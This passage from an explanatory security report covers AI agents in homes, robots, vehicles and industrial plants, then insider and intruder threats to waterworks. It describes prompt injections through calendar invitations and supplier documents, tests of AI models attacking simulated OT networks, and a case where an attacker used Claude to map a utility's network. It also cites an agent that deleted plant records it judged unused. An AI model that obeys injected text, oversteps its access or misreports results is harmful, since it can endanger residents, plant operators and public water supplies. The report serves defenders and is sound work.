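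The researchers rated the likelihood of each attack by averaging six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. The window attack required an ordinary laptop (3), university-level computing skills (2), no special moment (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a common request from the user (2):

$$\frac{3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2}{6} = 2.5$$

On their scale, a score of 2.4 or higher means "very likely". They then rated the financial, operational, safety and privacy impacts and used the worst rating. Opening the window had a minor operational impact, because the user could close it, but a severe safety impact and a critical privacy impact, because someone could climb in or photograph the residents. The resulting risk was critical, compared with high for the boiler.

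An average like this can understate the effect of a single strong obstacle. If the assistant asked for confirmation before every home command, and this reduced the last score from 2 to 0, the average would still be 2.17, or "likely", even if most users refused. The impact ratings are therefore more useful than the likelihoods for choosing what to protect.

Before the researchers published their findings, Google strengthened its confirmations for sensitive actions, its handling of web addresses and its detection of injected text. The researchers estimate that such measures can reduce the risks to between very low and medium. A household can reduce them further by not giving the assistant control of windows, doors or cameras.

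Other attacks on homes go through a manufacturer's servers. Fortune (2026) reports that the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal extracted the token that proved ownership of a DJI robot vacuum so that he could steer it with a game controller. DJI's servers accepted that token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, which gave him access to their live cameras and microphones. He reported the flaw and did not exploit it. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) describes a more physically dangerous demonstration, in which the researcher Andreas Makris controlled mowers in the United States from Germany and nearly ran over a journalist.

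### Robots and vehicles in public

IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) contrasts flaws in web applications, which leak data, with flaws in robots, which can harm people standing next to them. In a public place, the attacker may also be one of the people near the robot.

Olivier Laflamme took control of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot without plugging in a cable, which took about three months according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). The robot accepted set-up messages over Bluetooth from anyone nearby, and Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking whether they owned the robot. Laflamme combined these flaws with others to take control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. *CVE-2026-76640* (INCIBE, 2026), the Spanish cybersecurity agency's record of one of the flaws, confirms that an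 attacker needed no pairing or password and that firmware up to version 1.5.2 was vulnerable.

Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026 and released new firmware in September, which reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme also showed that one hijacked G1 could attack another, but demonstrated this only with two robots in one room. IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes an earlier takeover through the robots' Bluetooth set-up, which other researchers disclosed in September 2025.

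This kind of set-up service treats being nearby as a sign of ownership. That is tolerable in a detached house, where a stranger would have to stand in the garden to be close enough, but useless in a shopping centre. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) also reports exposed debugging connectors on the G1, which give a person left alone with the robot another way to access it.

A robot can leak information without being attacked. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that a G1 sent data about its condition and surroundings to servers in China every five minutes without notifying the user. Staff at a hospital that borrowed such a robot might not know it was sending this data.

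Vehicles and drones that interpret writing can also be attacked through signs. In simulated landings described in The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, a sign on a crowded roof led a drone to choose that roof over an empty one in about two thirds of attempts. But deceiving a model does not always make the vehicle fail, since a single wrong reading may pass before the vehicle has moved far. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, cite work showing that attacks are often designed without accounting for physical properties such as how quickly a car can brake or steer.

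Full wireless takeovers of products already on sale are stronger evidence than these simulations, so the wireless set-up and the cloud service come first in the table. The owner cannot repair either and may wait a long time for the manufacturer to do it. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) reports flaws in the whole fleet of Pudu Robotics, which makes robot waiters and delivery robots. Pudu ignored the researcher's emails until some of its biggest customers heard about the problem. A buyer can write a repair deadline into the contract, but a separate system that limits speed and avoids collisions offers some protection even while a flaw remains unfixed.

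### One agent in two places

In the Gemini attacks, the risk depended on where the assistant ran. The assistant could control home appliances through its mobile app, but an invitation could make it launch other apps only on Android phones, where the operating system allowed this. The researchers used this on an Android phone to make the assistant open Zoom and stream video of the user. The same invitation could not do this on an iPhone, even though the assistant used the same model.

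Moving an agent can also reverse the ranking of its entry points. Suppose a bakery has a cloud agent that reads customers' emails and books human couriers. The bakery later puts the same model in a delivery robot, which receives addresses only from the order system. The invented scores below divide damage by effort, as before, with each rated from 1 to 5 for an attacker with no authorised access.

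| Entry | In the cloud | In the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | 3/1 = 3 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Key to the cloud service | 4/4 = 1 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| Getting close to the machine | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/1 = 4 |

When the agent runs in the cloud, anyone can email it and perhaps extract other customers' addresses, but the computer is behind locked doors. When it runs in the robot, any pedestrian can reach the machine, but a hostile email has to pass through the order system and can at most misdirect a delivery. The bakery should spend first on limiting what an email can do in the cloud and on protecting the robot from people nearby. If it had left the mailbox connected to the robot, email would still score at least 3, and the robot would have two serious entry points, email and physical access.

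The amount of human control can also vary. Shahriar and colleagues grade agents from level 0, which only recommends, to level 3, which acts from start to finish with little or no human intervention. These levels describe the authority that designers give a system, not the ability of its model, so an assistant that waits for a clerk's approval and a robot that acts without waiting can run on the same model.

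### Defences that stop working

Human approval works well for payments, which can usually wait until someone has read the request. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 69 metres if its supervisor takes five seconds to read and answer a request. A delivery robot at walking pace can stop and wait, but a car on a motorway often can't do so safely. The car's owner can still approve the destination and the permitted area before the journey, but conventional software has to enforce those limits on the way.

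An operator with a remote stop button is not a complete substitute. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. Anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could steer it or trigger its emergency stop without a password, and an attacker on the local network could cut off the real operator. The advisory listed no fix. A button on the robot's body works without the network, but it also lets any passer-by stop the robot. For a slow machine on a pavement, that risk is usually preferable.

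A locked room protects a server well, but a delivery robot has to work in public places, where attackers can physically reach it. Like an unstaffed pumping station, it therefore needs cryptographic keys that don't give access to any other device or system.

A home firewall blocks connections from outside, but a robot vacuum typically opens its own connection to the manufacturer and receives commands through it. A researcher found that someone with a certificate taken from one Shark vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region. Modern Robotics & A.I. advises putting gadgets on their own Wi-Fi network, which is still worthwhile because it keeps a hijacked vacuum away from the family's computers, though it doesn't stop an attacker from reaching the vacuum.

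Agents outdoors also have a harder time refusing input from strangers. An office can restrict its agent to known suppliers, but a self-driving car has to take account of road signs, pedestrians and other drivers it has never encountered.

### Are the environments becoming alike?

Arguably, the place matters less and less, because offices, homes and robots increasingly use the same models and cloud services. Good evidence supports part of this argument. Shahriar and colleagues found OpenAI's GPT models in nearly all the research they reviewed, and Microsoft calls the Model Context Protocol the de facto standard for connecting models to tools. The package malware of 2026 exploited the configuration files of three competing assistants. The Drift and DJI incidents each show how one cloud service can expose hundreds or thousands of customers at once.

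When systems in several environments share a model, an attacker can prepare one hostile text and try it in each of them. The text may succeed at different rates, as Anthropic found when the same model resisted injections better while calling tools than while operating a screen. The damage also depends on the environment. A successful attack could leak a customer list in an office, open a window in a home or cause a collision on a road. GPT's popularity in research papers doesn't show how many deployed robots use it. The DJI, Shark and G1 attacks exploited faults in identity checks and device software, which would remain if the manufacturer changed the model.

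Robot flaws are also less likely to have a confirmed fix. In the robot database, 127 of 255 robot-specific flaws (49.8%) had one, compared with 90% for AI software. Poor record-keeping by robot manufacturers may explain part of the gap, but owners cannot rely on unconfirmed fixes.

Offices, homes and public places therefore share models, connectors, software packages and cloud accounts, but they differ in who can reach the agent, what it has authority to do, how much time there is to stop it and whether the harm can be undone. Suppliers can often repair a shared part for everyone at once. In July 2026, for example, SharkNinja corrected the permissions on its cloud service, and owners did not have to install anything. Suppliers cannot remotely fix an unlocked window or the risks to a robot alone on a pavement in this way, so owners still have to answer the five questions for each place where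 they put an agent.

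## Industrial plants: where agents sit and how attackers reach them

An industrial agent reads documents from many outsiders, as an office agent does, and its mistakes can injure people, as a robot's can. The harm a hijacked agent can do depends largely on how far down the Purdue levels its commands reach, from the business network (levels 4 and 5) to the pumps and valves (level 0).

### Why plants put availability before secrecy

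Office staff who suspect an intruder can usually disconnect, update and restart their computers, but in a plant each of these steps can do damage. If a waterworks stops its pumps suddenly, pressure in the pipes drops and dirty groundwater can seep in through cracks. A chemical reactor may overheat when its cooling stops, and molten glass can set inside a furnace that loses power. A defender who pulls the wrong cable can cause the accident the attacker wanted, so operators shut a process down in a planned order.

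Most plant data needs little secrecy. A stranger gains almost nothing by reading the tank levels, but an operator who can't see them may let a tank run dry. Passwords and engineering drawings do need protection, but few plants would stop their pumps to prevent a data leak.

Updating a controller usually requires a restart, and it can't control any equipment while it restarts. A new version can also behave differently with the surrounding machinery, so engineers test it first and then wait for a planned shutdown to install it. If a plant updates its controllers once a year and flaws become public at random times, each flaw stays unpatched for an average of six months after it becomes public.

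Scanning an industrial network for flaws can disrupt it, because the scanner sends unexpected messages to every device it finds and an old controller may freeze when it receives one. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, industrial systems are so sensitive to unexpected traffic that even a failed attack can stop operations. An agent that scans the network only to list the equipment could also do this. Recording existing traffic without sending any messages is safer, but it misses devices that rarely send anything.

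### Three agents at different depths

| Agent | Purdue level | What a hijacking could reach | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst, which studies exported data | 4 | Reports, work orders, copies of drawings and records | No connection into the plant; the engineer who reads the report |
| Adviser, which proposes actions to operators | 3, with proposals shown at 2 | Any setpoint the operator accepts | The operator, limits in the PLC, the safety system |
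| Control agent that writes setpoints | 2 or 3, writing to 1 | Any setpoint the PLC permits | Limits in the PLC, the safety system, mechanical limits |
| Control agent that writes controller code | 2 or 3, writing to 1 | Anything the PLC can do | Review before loading, the safety system, mechanical limits |

Suppose the waterworks has an analyst agent that predicts when pumps will need new bearings, and hidden text in a contractor's report makes the agent rate a worn pump as healthy. The text can't move anything in the plant, but an engineer who believes the agent's report postpones the repair. A one-way link out of the plant doesn't prevent this, because the harm comes through the engineer's decision.

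The dosing agent at the waterworks is an adviser. It would become a control agent if it were allowed to send setpoints to the PLC without a person's approval. On the map, a false note in the maintenance log would then reach the PLC in four arrows instead of five, and no person would be on the path.

Letting an agent write controller code is far more dangerous than letting it change setpoints, because the code contains the limits on those setpoints. A hijacked agent that can change only the setpoint must stay within the permitted dose range. If it can change the code, it can remove the limits, or write a program that behaves normally in tests and gives the wrong dose months later. Many PLCs have a key switch that blocks new code until someone turns it at the cabinet. This is an easy way to keep a person involved, provided nobody leaves the key in the programming position.

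### Which of these agents plants already use

CISA and its partners place language models mostly in the business network and describe predictive machine-learning models as typical at levels 0 to 3. Some modern PLCs, for example, run small pre-trained models that detect odd readings. The agencies list established and potential uses together, so their list does not show how common each one is. According to *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an opinion article in the trade publication Manufacturing Business Technology, most plants have not formally deployed agents in OT.

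This thin evidence suggests that language models that analyse exported data are in ordinary use, and that those that advise operators are at an early stage. A language model that writes setpoints or controller code in a working plant is probably still a pilot. Conventional optimisation software has changed setpoints automatically for decades, but it calculates from a fixed set of measurements, so an attacker cannot hijack it with a sentence in a maintenance log.

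Unofficial agents may be a bigger part of the problem than official deployments. An engineer might install an agent on a laptop to write reports, then use the same laptop to log in to the SCADA system. Manufacturing Business Technology notes that the agent inherits whatever access that session has. In one example, an engineer asks an agent to speed up a laptop, and the agent deletes production records on a shared plant drive because they look unused. The owner's map would show this agent at level 4, if at all, although it can act at level 2 or 3. Using separate laptops for plant access would close that route.

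### False facts in industrial documents

Plant agents often read data sheets, inspection notes and quotations from other companies. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested how easily an attacker can corrupt the records that language models produce from such documents. Five models carried out six tasks, including writing maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, and summarising chemical hazards from a supplier's safety sheet. The researchers hid a malicious instruction in the document or added it to the end of the prompt. The attack succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%).

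Some instructions told the model to ignore its task, omit information, change the required format or leak something confidential. The most successful kind told it to replace a true value with a false one, which worked in 74% of procurement trials and 97% of trials with maintenance work orders. Watson and colleagues suggest that models accept such instructions because they look like normal requests to correct a figure.

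The choice of model made the largest difference. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against a Claude Sonnet model. Claude never followed an instruction to override its task, but it accepted false values in 45% of trials, while GPT-4o accepted them in all of them.

The 65.1% average is a poor estimate of the risk from current models, because three of the five models tested were small and open-weight, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. It is more relevant to a plant that runs a small model on site to keep its data private. The average is also too high for an outsider who can write only in the document. Those attacks succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for instructions added to the prompt.

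The researchers counted an attack as successful if the planted text appeared in the output, so a warning that quoted the text could count too. Such warnings can still do harm. In one trial, Claude flagged a suspicious passage but repeated the confidential reference number from it.

A strict output format can stop a model from adding unexpected fields, but it doesn't prevent a false number in an expected field. Watson and colleagues recommend checking each fact against several sources. For a work order, the harness could compare the vibration reading in the technician's note with the one in the plant's database and send any mismatch to an engineer.

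### The December 2025 guidance on AI in plants

In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners accept the use of AI in plants but advise keeping it away from direct control where possible. They prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the agent. For example, the plant's database could send a copy of the tank levels every hour to a server between the plant and business networks, where the agent would read them. The agent would have no standing access to the plant, so an attacker who hijacked it would have no open connection into the plant network.

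An adviser's proposals still have to get back into the plant. The waterworks operator can retype the few doses they accept, but a plant that needs changes every minute would need an inbound channel that accepts only a number within a fixed range.

For active control, the agencies advise limiting what AI does without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They suggest that software stop and ask a person when a value crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. This reduces approval fatigue, but it cannot work for control loops that must respond within milliseconds, so those should stay with conventional controllers.

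The guidance also calls for a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation whenever the AI's output falls below a set standard. Someone has to choose that standard in advance, and software outside the agent has to apply it, because a hijacked agent will not report its own failure. Operators also have to keep the manual skills to run the plant when the AI fails, and the agencies warn that they may lose those skills if they rely on it.

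Two smaller recommendations would help with hijacked agents. The agencies want the AI to have its own identity in logs, separate from those of people and ordinary machines, so that an investigator can tell an agent's command from an operator's. They also want buyers to ask whether a product's AI features work without a constant internet connection and whether the owner can switch them off. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so a plant can acquire an agent by replacing a broken part.

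Keeping agents out does not help against an attacker who is already inside the plant network. Capra, Forbes and colleagues (2026) therefore argue for zero trust in OT in *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack*, an article in a magazine from the consulting and technology firm Booz Allen Hamilton. Under zero trust, a connection gets no privileges merely for coming from inside the network, and software checks the sender's identity and permissions on every request. Many controllers cannot make these checks because their protocols don't authenticate the sender, so a gateway in front of them has to do it. The gateway must still let an emergency stop through if its login service fails, a requirement that zero trust systems in offices rarely have.

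### AI models attack a test plant

A remote attacker often starts in a plant's business network, and even a well-protected one may no longer keep the attacker out. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took over the network's research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

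The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than intended. The result doesn't show that AI can break into any well-defended company, but a plant's owner would still be unwise to rely on the business network as the main barrier.

In October 2026, Booz Allen published a test of AI models attacking industrial systems. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes an isolated laboratory in Virginia with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The firm divided the network into zones like those of a factory. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) adds that Booz Allen used two unnamed advanced models. The models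 received general directions and the boundaries of the network's sections, but no engineering documents.

The models achieved all eight objectives. In one run, a model took its first action in the control zone little more than 16 minutes after breaching the perimeter. In another, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrative control and moved it. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. The main change was speed, because the models did in a single run what normally takes several specialists days.

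The most important finding for plant owners is that a single SCADA gateway, a server that connects the SCADA software to the equipment, already had authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. Whoever controlled the gateway could send commands to all of those PLCs without logging in to any of them. The model also took over the control-room display, after a first attempt changed the wrong version of it. Its output noted that an attacker could falsify the screens while changing the process. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that this was only an inference, and the test did not show that false measurements would deceive a real operator.

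Firewalls, network separation and protective software on computers delayed or blocked some of the models' actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run a local-control setting prevented a motor from being started remotely. The models often found another method or route, but each detour gives defenders time and may trigger an alarm. InfoCom reports that the models became harder to notice once they used the plant's own protocols and trusted connections. Defenders therefore have to monitor for unusual commands, such as a change to controller code at night, as well as unfamiliar programs.

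People approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect, so the test does not show how well the models would do alone. A real attacker would not wait for approval, so an attack might go faster, but no reviewer would reject actions likely to break the equipment or raise an alarm.

Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment, and it describes the results as preliminary. It also has a commercial interest in the threat, since it sells Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against attacks by AI, and its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises a monitoring service for industrial systems. This is a reason for other laboratories to repeat the test, particularly on networks that a different organisation has built. The lesson about the gateway depends less on Booz Allen's judgement, because any owner can count a gateway's connections.

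### What the test implies for a plant's own agent

Unlike the laboratory models, which were attackers from the start, a plant's own agent begins as a trusted program. If someone hijacks it, it may already have the connections that the attacking models had to find. The defender would then lose the warning time that those models gave while they searched, such as the 16 minutes one of them took to get from the perimeter to the control zone.

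Suppose the waterworks' adviser reads live tank levels through a SCADA gateway, using an account that can also send commands. The owner considers the adviser read-only because it has never sent a command, but it can reach every controller connected to the gateway, perhaps including some at pumping stations that have nothing to do with chlorine. A read-only account would reduce that reach, and giving the adviser an exported copy of the data instead would remove its connection to the gateway. The gateway itself should be able to write only to the controllers that operators need to command through it.

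The comparison is limited because Booz Allen told the models to attack and let them write and run their own programs. A plant agent would have to obey hostile text and have a tool that could carry out the attack. If its only tool places a number on the operator's screen, the skills the models showed in Virginia would be of little use. An agent with a shell on a computer connected to the gateway is much closer to what Booz Allen tested.

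Recovering from an attack involves checking what the plant produced and restoring its control systems, as well as restarting the machines. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical factory that cannot tell which parts it made under the right conditions, because an intruder had access to the production records. Similarly, the waterworks would need chlorine measurements from a separate instrument to know during which hours its water was safe. Booz Allen recommends keeping tested backups of controller code, settings and operator screens, and practicing how to restore them.

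### Attacks on working plants

On 19 August 2026, CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI against Siemens S7 controllers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attackers searched for controllers exposed to the internet, then used AI to write scripts for breaking in and moving further into the network. Their custom tools imitated legitimate monitoring software and could read or change a controller's memory, settings and program. The agencies think the attackers were mainly studying their targets and preparing for later disruption.

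The agencies' advice is mostly conventional. Owners should list every S7 controller, install critical updates, take controllers off the internet and accept connections only from authorised engineering computers. They should also disable unused services and require a second proof of identity for remote access. The agencies single out plants whose contractors have remote access, because the owner may not know that a controller is exposed. None of these steps depends on detecting AI, and blocking outside access to a controller protects it equally against scripts written by AI and by people.

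An attempted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, shows how AI can help attackers find a route to controllers that are not exposed. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a security company's examination of more than 350 files from the intrusion, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written. An unknown attacker with no earlier plan to attack industrial equipment broke into the utility's business network in January 2026 and asked Claude to explore it. Claude identified one server as a gateway to the plant's systems and rated it a valuable target.

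Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords. All of them failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the OT network. The attacker had badly compromised the utility's business network, so a strong password on a single server may have protected the plant. Dragos found no new industrial attack technique, but it estimates that AI reduced the work of mapping the network and building tools from days or weeks to hours. It concludes that plants need monitoring inside their OT networks as well as barriers around them. That is sensible given how close the attacker came to the OT network, though Dragos sells this kind of monitoring.

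### Does process knowledge still protect plants?

Attackers can often send commands to a controller easily, but they need to understand the industrial process to know which commands will cause lasting damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that gaining this knowledge has long been the main obstacle. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder changed valve positions so that liquid refrigerant flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. By contrast, the developers of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, left its industrial functions unfinished, and a logic error made it delete itself before it did anything.

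Less skilled attackers can still cause disruption. In its account of the Booz Allen test, Help Net Security mentions recent attacks on water utilities in at least seven US states and one that stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Some of the attacks on water utilities caused pressure loss and flooding. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI. The need for process knowledge therefore seems to protect plants more from precise, lasting sabotage than from a few days of disruption.

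Language models can supply some of the missing knowledge. The security company Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against simulated water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best produced workable plans about 90% of the time, compared with 36.2% for the best open-weight model. Some plans skipped essential steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Yeniçağ puts the same three models' rate of full success between 17.9% and 31.9%, so "workable" apparently did not mean ready to carry out.

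Tests with equipment and simulations also suggest a lower barrier for attackers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that researchers at the security firm Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack on a known flaw from one controller to another, but found that significant hurdles remained without human guidance. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that researchers at a US national laboratory saved a great deal of time by using Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Those researchers were experts, so the time they saved does not show what a beginner could achieve.

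A model can explain how chlorination works, but its training doesn't cover which pump at a particular waterworks has no spare. That information is in drawings, alarm lists and staff memories. CISA and its partners consider engineering configuration data highly valuable to attackers, partly because it stays accurate for years, and advise against sharing sensitive data with externally hosted models. Kaspersky's researchers expect attackers to eventually benefit from the industrial problems that companies put to public models. This is speculative because it depends on what data the suppliers keep and use for training.

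A plant's own agent is a more immediate source of information about the plant. An analyst agent that can't operate any valves may still have access to the drawings, maintenance history and list of weak pumps, and a hijacker could ask it to explain them. Owners who judge an agent only by the commands it can send would miss this risk. The waterworks' dosing agent needs the tank levels, recent doses and permitted range, but not the drawings of the dosing station.

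## Insiders and outside physical attackers in industrial plants

An operator at a waterworks can look up the dosing station's drawings, log in to the SCADA system and unlock the gate without breaking any rules. A stranger who climbs the fence at night can do none of this and may have only a few minutes before guards arrive. Barriers, alarms and a quick response can stop the stranger, but the waterworks has to let its own staff through the barriers every day.

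### Access, authority and knowledge

The IAEA's guidance for nuclear sites lists three advantages insiders can have over outsiders. Access covers rooms, equipment, documents and computer systems, including remote log-ins. Authority is the power to carry out operations or direct others. Knowledge ranges from a rough idea of the site to an expert's understanding of its alarms and safety systems. One advantage can be enough, as in the IAEA's example of a headquarters manager who has little physical access to the site but can still issue a counterfeit order to deliver material to an outside address.

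Insiders can also choose the weakest target and the best moment, such as a maintenance day. Some prepare for weeks by tampering with safety equipment, or set off an alarm to see how long the response takes.

Fences, firewalls and logins are designed to stop people who lack permission, but an operator who wants to underdose the town's water already has it. The operator's badge opens the gate, the password unlocks the control screen, and the firewall passes the new setpoint because it comes from an approved computer. Slowing the attacker down doesn't help much either because, as the IAEA points out, an insider with privileged access may be able to attack physically separate systems remotely and simultaneously. For computer systems, the IAEA therefore recommends relying on prevention and, even more, on detection and response.

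Barriers inside the plant are still useful. If only four people can open the dosing station, the other forty employees would have to break in, as an outsider would.

### Controls for people who already have access

The IAEA recommends dividing areas, duties, working hours and information so that one person is unlikely to have everything needed for an attack. At the waterworks, one engineer could write new controller code and another could load it, and neither could edit the log. A malicious engineer would then have to recruit or deceive the colleague, or exceed the job's normal permissions, any of which would give someone a chance to notice.

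Narrow permissions follow the principle of least privilege. For example, an operator's account might work only during that operator's shifts and allow changes only to the doses at one station. Narrow permissions also limit honest mistakes.

Two-person approval requires two people to agree to a sensitive action. Suppose one reviewer overlooks a harmful change one time in ten. Two reviewers who judge independently would both overlook it one time in a hundred, but if the second trusts the first, they would still miss it one time in ten. The IAEA therefore wants both people to be trained to recognise a wrong action and to have a clear view of each other and of the material they are guarding. It also advises managers to rotate the pairs, because long friendship makes people complacent. On a screen, a clear view means that the second person sees the tank levels and the proposed dose directly, without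 relying on the first person's summary.

A small waterworks may have only one operator on duty at night. That operator could make small changes alone but call a colleague to approve larger ones from another computer. Raising an alarm or switching to a tested fallback should never require a second person, because waiting could be dangerous.

The IAEA also wants sites to record every access, and every attempted access, to sensitive rooms and computers. The people whose actions appear in a log shouldn't be able to change it. Events may look trivial until an investigator puts them together, such as a failed login on Monday, an unscheduled visit to the dosing station on Wednesday and a changed alarm limit on Friday. Logs can also deter people, since the IAEA expects a non-violent insider to give up if identification is likely, but a shared password removes most of this benefit.

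The IAEA recommends cancelling people's physical and computer access when they leave, and changing the passwords, door codes and encryption keys they knew. This is harder with contractors because the waterworks doesn't employ them and may not hear that one has resigned. Its contract should therefore oblige the supplier to report departures immediately and recover any equipment.

Employers can also check identity, work history and possible motives, such as heavy debts or a grudge, though privacy law limits this in many countries. The IAEA advises repeating the checks during employment because circumstances change. It also recommends good working conditions and help for staff in difficulty. These measures are hard to evaluate, but few others can reduce both the wish and the opportunity to attack.

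### How long an intruder has

Against an outside physical attacker, the main question is whether guards can arrive in time. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, presented a method of estimating this that was simple enough for a pocket calculator. The name stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. The method comes from Sandia, a US national laboratory. Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* defines the probability of interruption as the chance that the response force arrives before the attackers have completed their task. For a path with several sensors, the calculation is

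$$P_I = \sum_i \left[\prod_{j<i}(1-p_j)\right] p_i\, r_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that sensor $i$ leads to a valid alarm and $r_i$ is the probability that guards who respond to that alarm arrive in time. The product in brackets is the probability that every earlier sensor missed the intruder.

Suppose an intruder at a fictional plant has to cross a fence and then force a door. The fence sensor detects the intruder with probability 0.5, when the attack still needs 300 seconds. The door sensor detects the intruder with probability 0.9, but only 120 seconds then remain. The guards need 180 seconds to arrive, so they are in time only if the fence sensor detects the intruder. The probability of interruption is therefore 0.5, and the door sensor does not increase it.

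If the owner adds 90 seconds of delay after the door, for example with a steel cage around the controller, an alarm at the door leaves 210 seconds. Both sensors now help:

$$P_I = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.95$$

The same 90 seconds would be wasted between the fence and the door, because an alarm at the door would still come too late.

| Change to the plant | Time left after fence alarm | Time left after door alarm | Guards need | Probability of interruption |
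|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 s | 120 s | 180 s | 0.50 |
| Better fence sensor (0.9) | 300 s | 120 s | 180 s | 0.90 |
| 90 s more delay before the door | 390 s | 120 s | 180 s | 0.50 |
| 90 s more delay after the door | 390 s | 210 s | 180 s | 0.95 |
| Faster guards | 300 s | 120 s | 110 s | 0.95 |

These results assume that everyone takes exactly the expected time. In practice a guard may be at the far end of the site, or the intruder may have practised on the same lock. If the time left $T$ and the response time $R$ follow normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_R$, then

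$$r = \Phi\left(\frac{\bar T - \bar R}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_R^2}}\right)$$

where the bars mark averages and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With standard deviations of 30% of each average, the original plant hardly changes, at 0.52. But the plant with the steel cage drops from 0.95 to 0.76, because a margin of 30 seconds at the door is too small to rely on.

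The detection figures can also be too high. Sandia National Laboratories (2005) counts an intruder as detected only if the sensor works, the signal reaches the alarm station and a person judges the alarm to be real. If foxes set off the sensors so often that guards ignore one alarm in five, the effective probabilities fall to 0.4 and 0.72. In the simple calculation, the plant with the cage then scores 0.83 instead of 0.95.

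*Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* (Chapman and Harlan, 1985) applies the method to a single path. An owner has to repeat it for every plausible path, because an intruder who knows the site will avoid the best-protected one. The method also estimates only the chance that guards arrive in time, and they may still fail to stop an armed group.

Barriers at an unstaffed pumping station usually can't delay an intruder until help arrives. If the police need 20 minutes, no affordable door will hold a determined intruder that long. But an operator who sees the alarm from a distant control room could respond by closing the station's outlet valve within a minute, well before the intruder reaches the controller. This works only if the intruder can't reopen the valve by hand or cut the link used to close it.

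Power cables and substations have the same problem on a larger scale. On 3 January 2026, arsonists damaged power cables in south-west Berlin and cut off about 45,000 households in freezing weather. No guard interrupted them, and the response was emergency shelters, generators and repairs. The last customers got power back on 7 January. An owner who can't guard every kilometre of cable can still reduce the harm by keeping spare parts and building a second supply route far enough from the first that one fire can't destroy both.

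### Why the timeline does not fit an insider

An operator with a valid badge and password sets off neither alarm in the fictional plant, so both detection probabilities are zero. The probability of interruption is then also zero, however fast the guards are. If the operator has the key to the steel cage, the cage doesn't help either.

The timeline of an insider attack is also hard to define. An insider might disable an alarm in March, wait to see whether anyone notices, and change a dose in June. The IAEA warns that the acts may come in an unexpected order with long pauses between them, so a path or timeline may not apply. It suggests writing scenarios instead, in which the owner pairs a particular target with a particular type of insider, lists the actions that person would have to take, and notes which protective measures each action would encounter.

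Repeated acts give the defender more chances to detect an insider. Suppose an insider makes one small harmful change a week for 26 weeks, and an independent weekly review has a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching at least one is $1 - 0.95^{26}$, or about 74%. But detection may come after months of harm, and if every change stays below the review's threshold, all 26 will pass. A review of long-term trends could reveal a slow drift that weekly reviews miss.

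### The Maroochy sewage attacks

In early 2000 the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, a district in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, describes the case largely from court records. The system's 142 pumping stations communicated with a central computer by radio. Pumps did not run when they should have, alarms failed to reach the computer, and the computer lost contact with pumping stations. Staff first blamed installation errors, but the settings kept changing after they reinstalled all the software.

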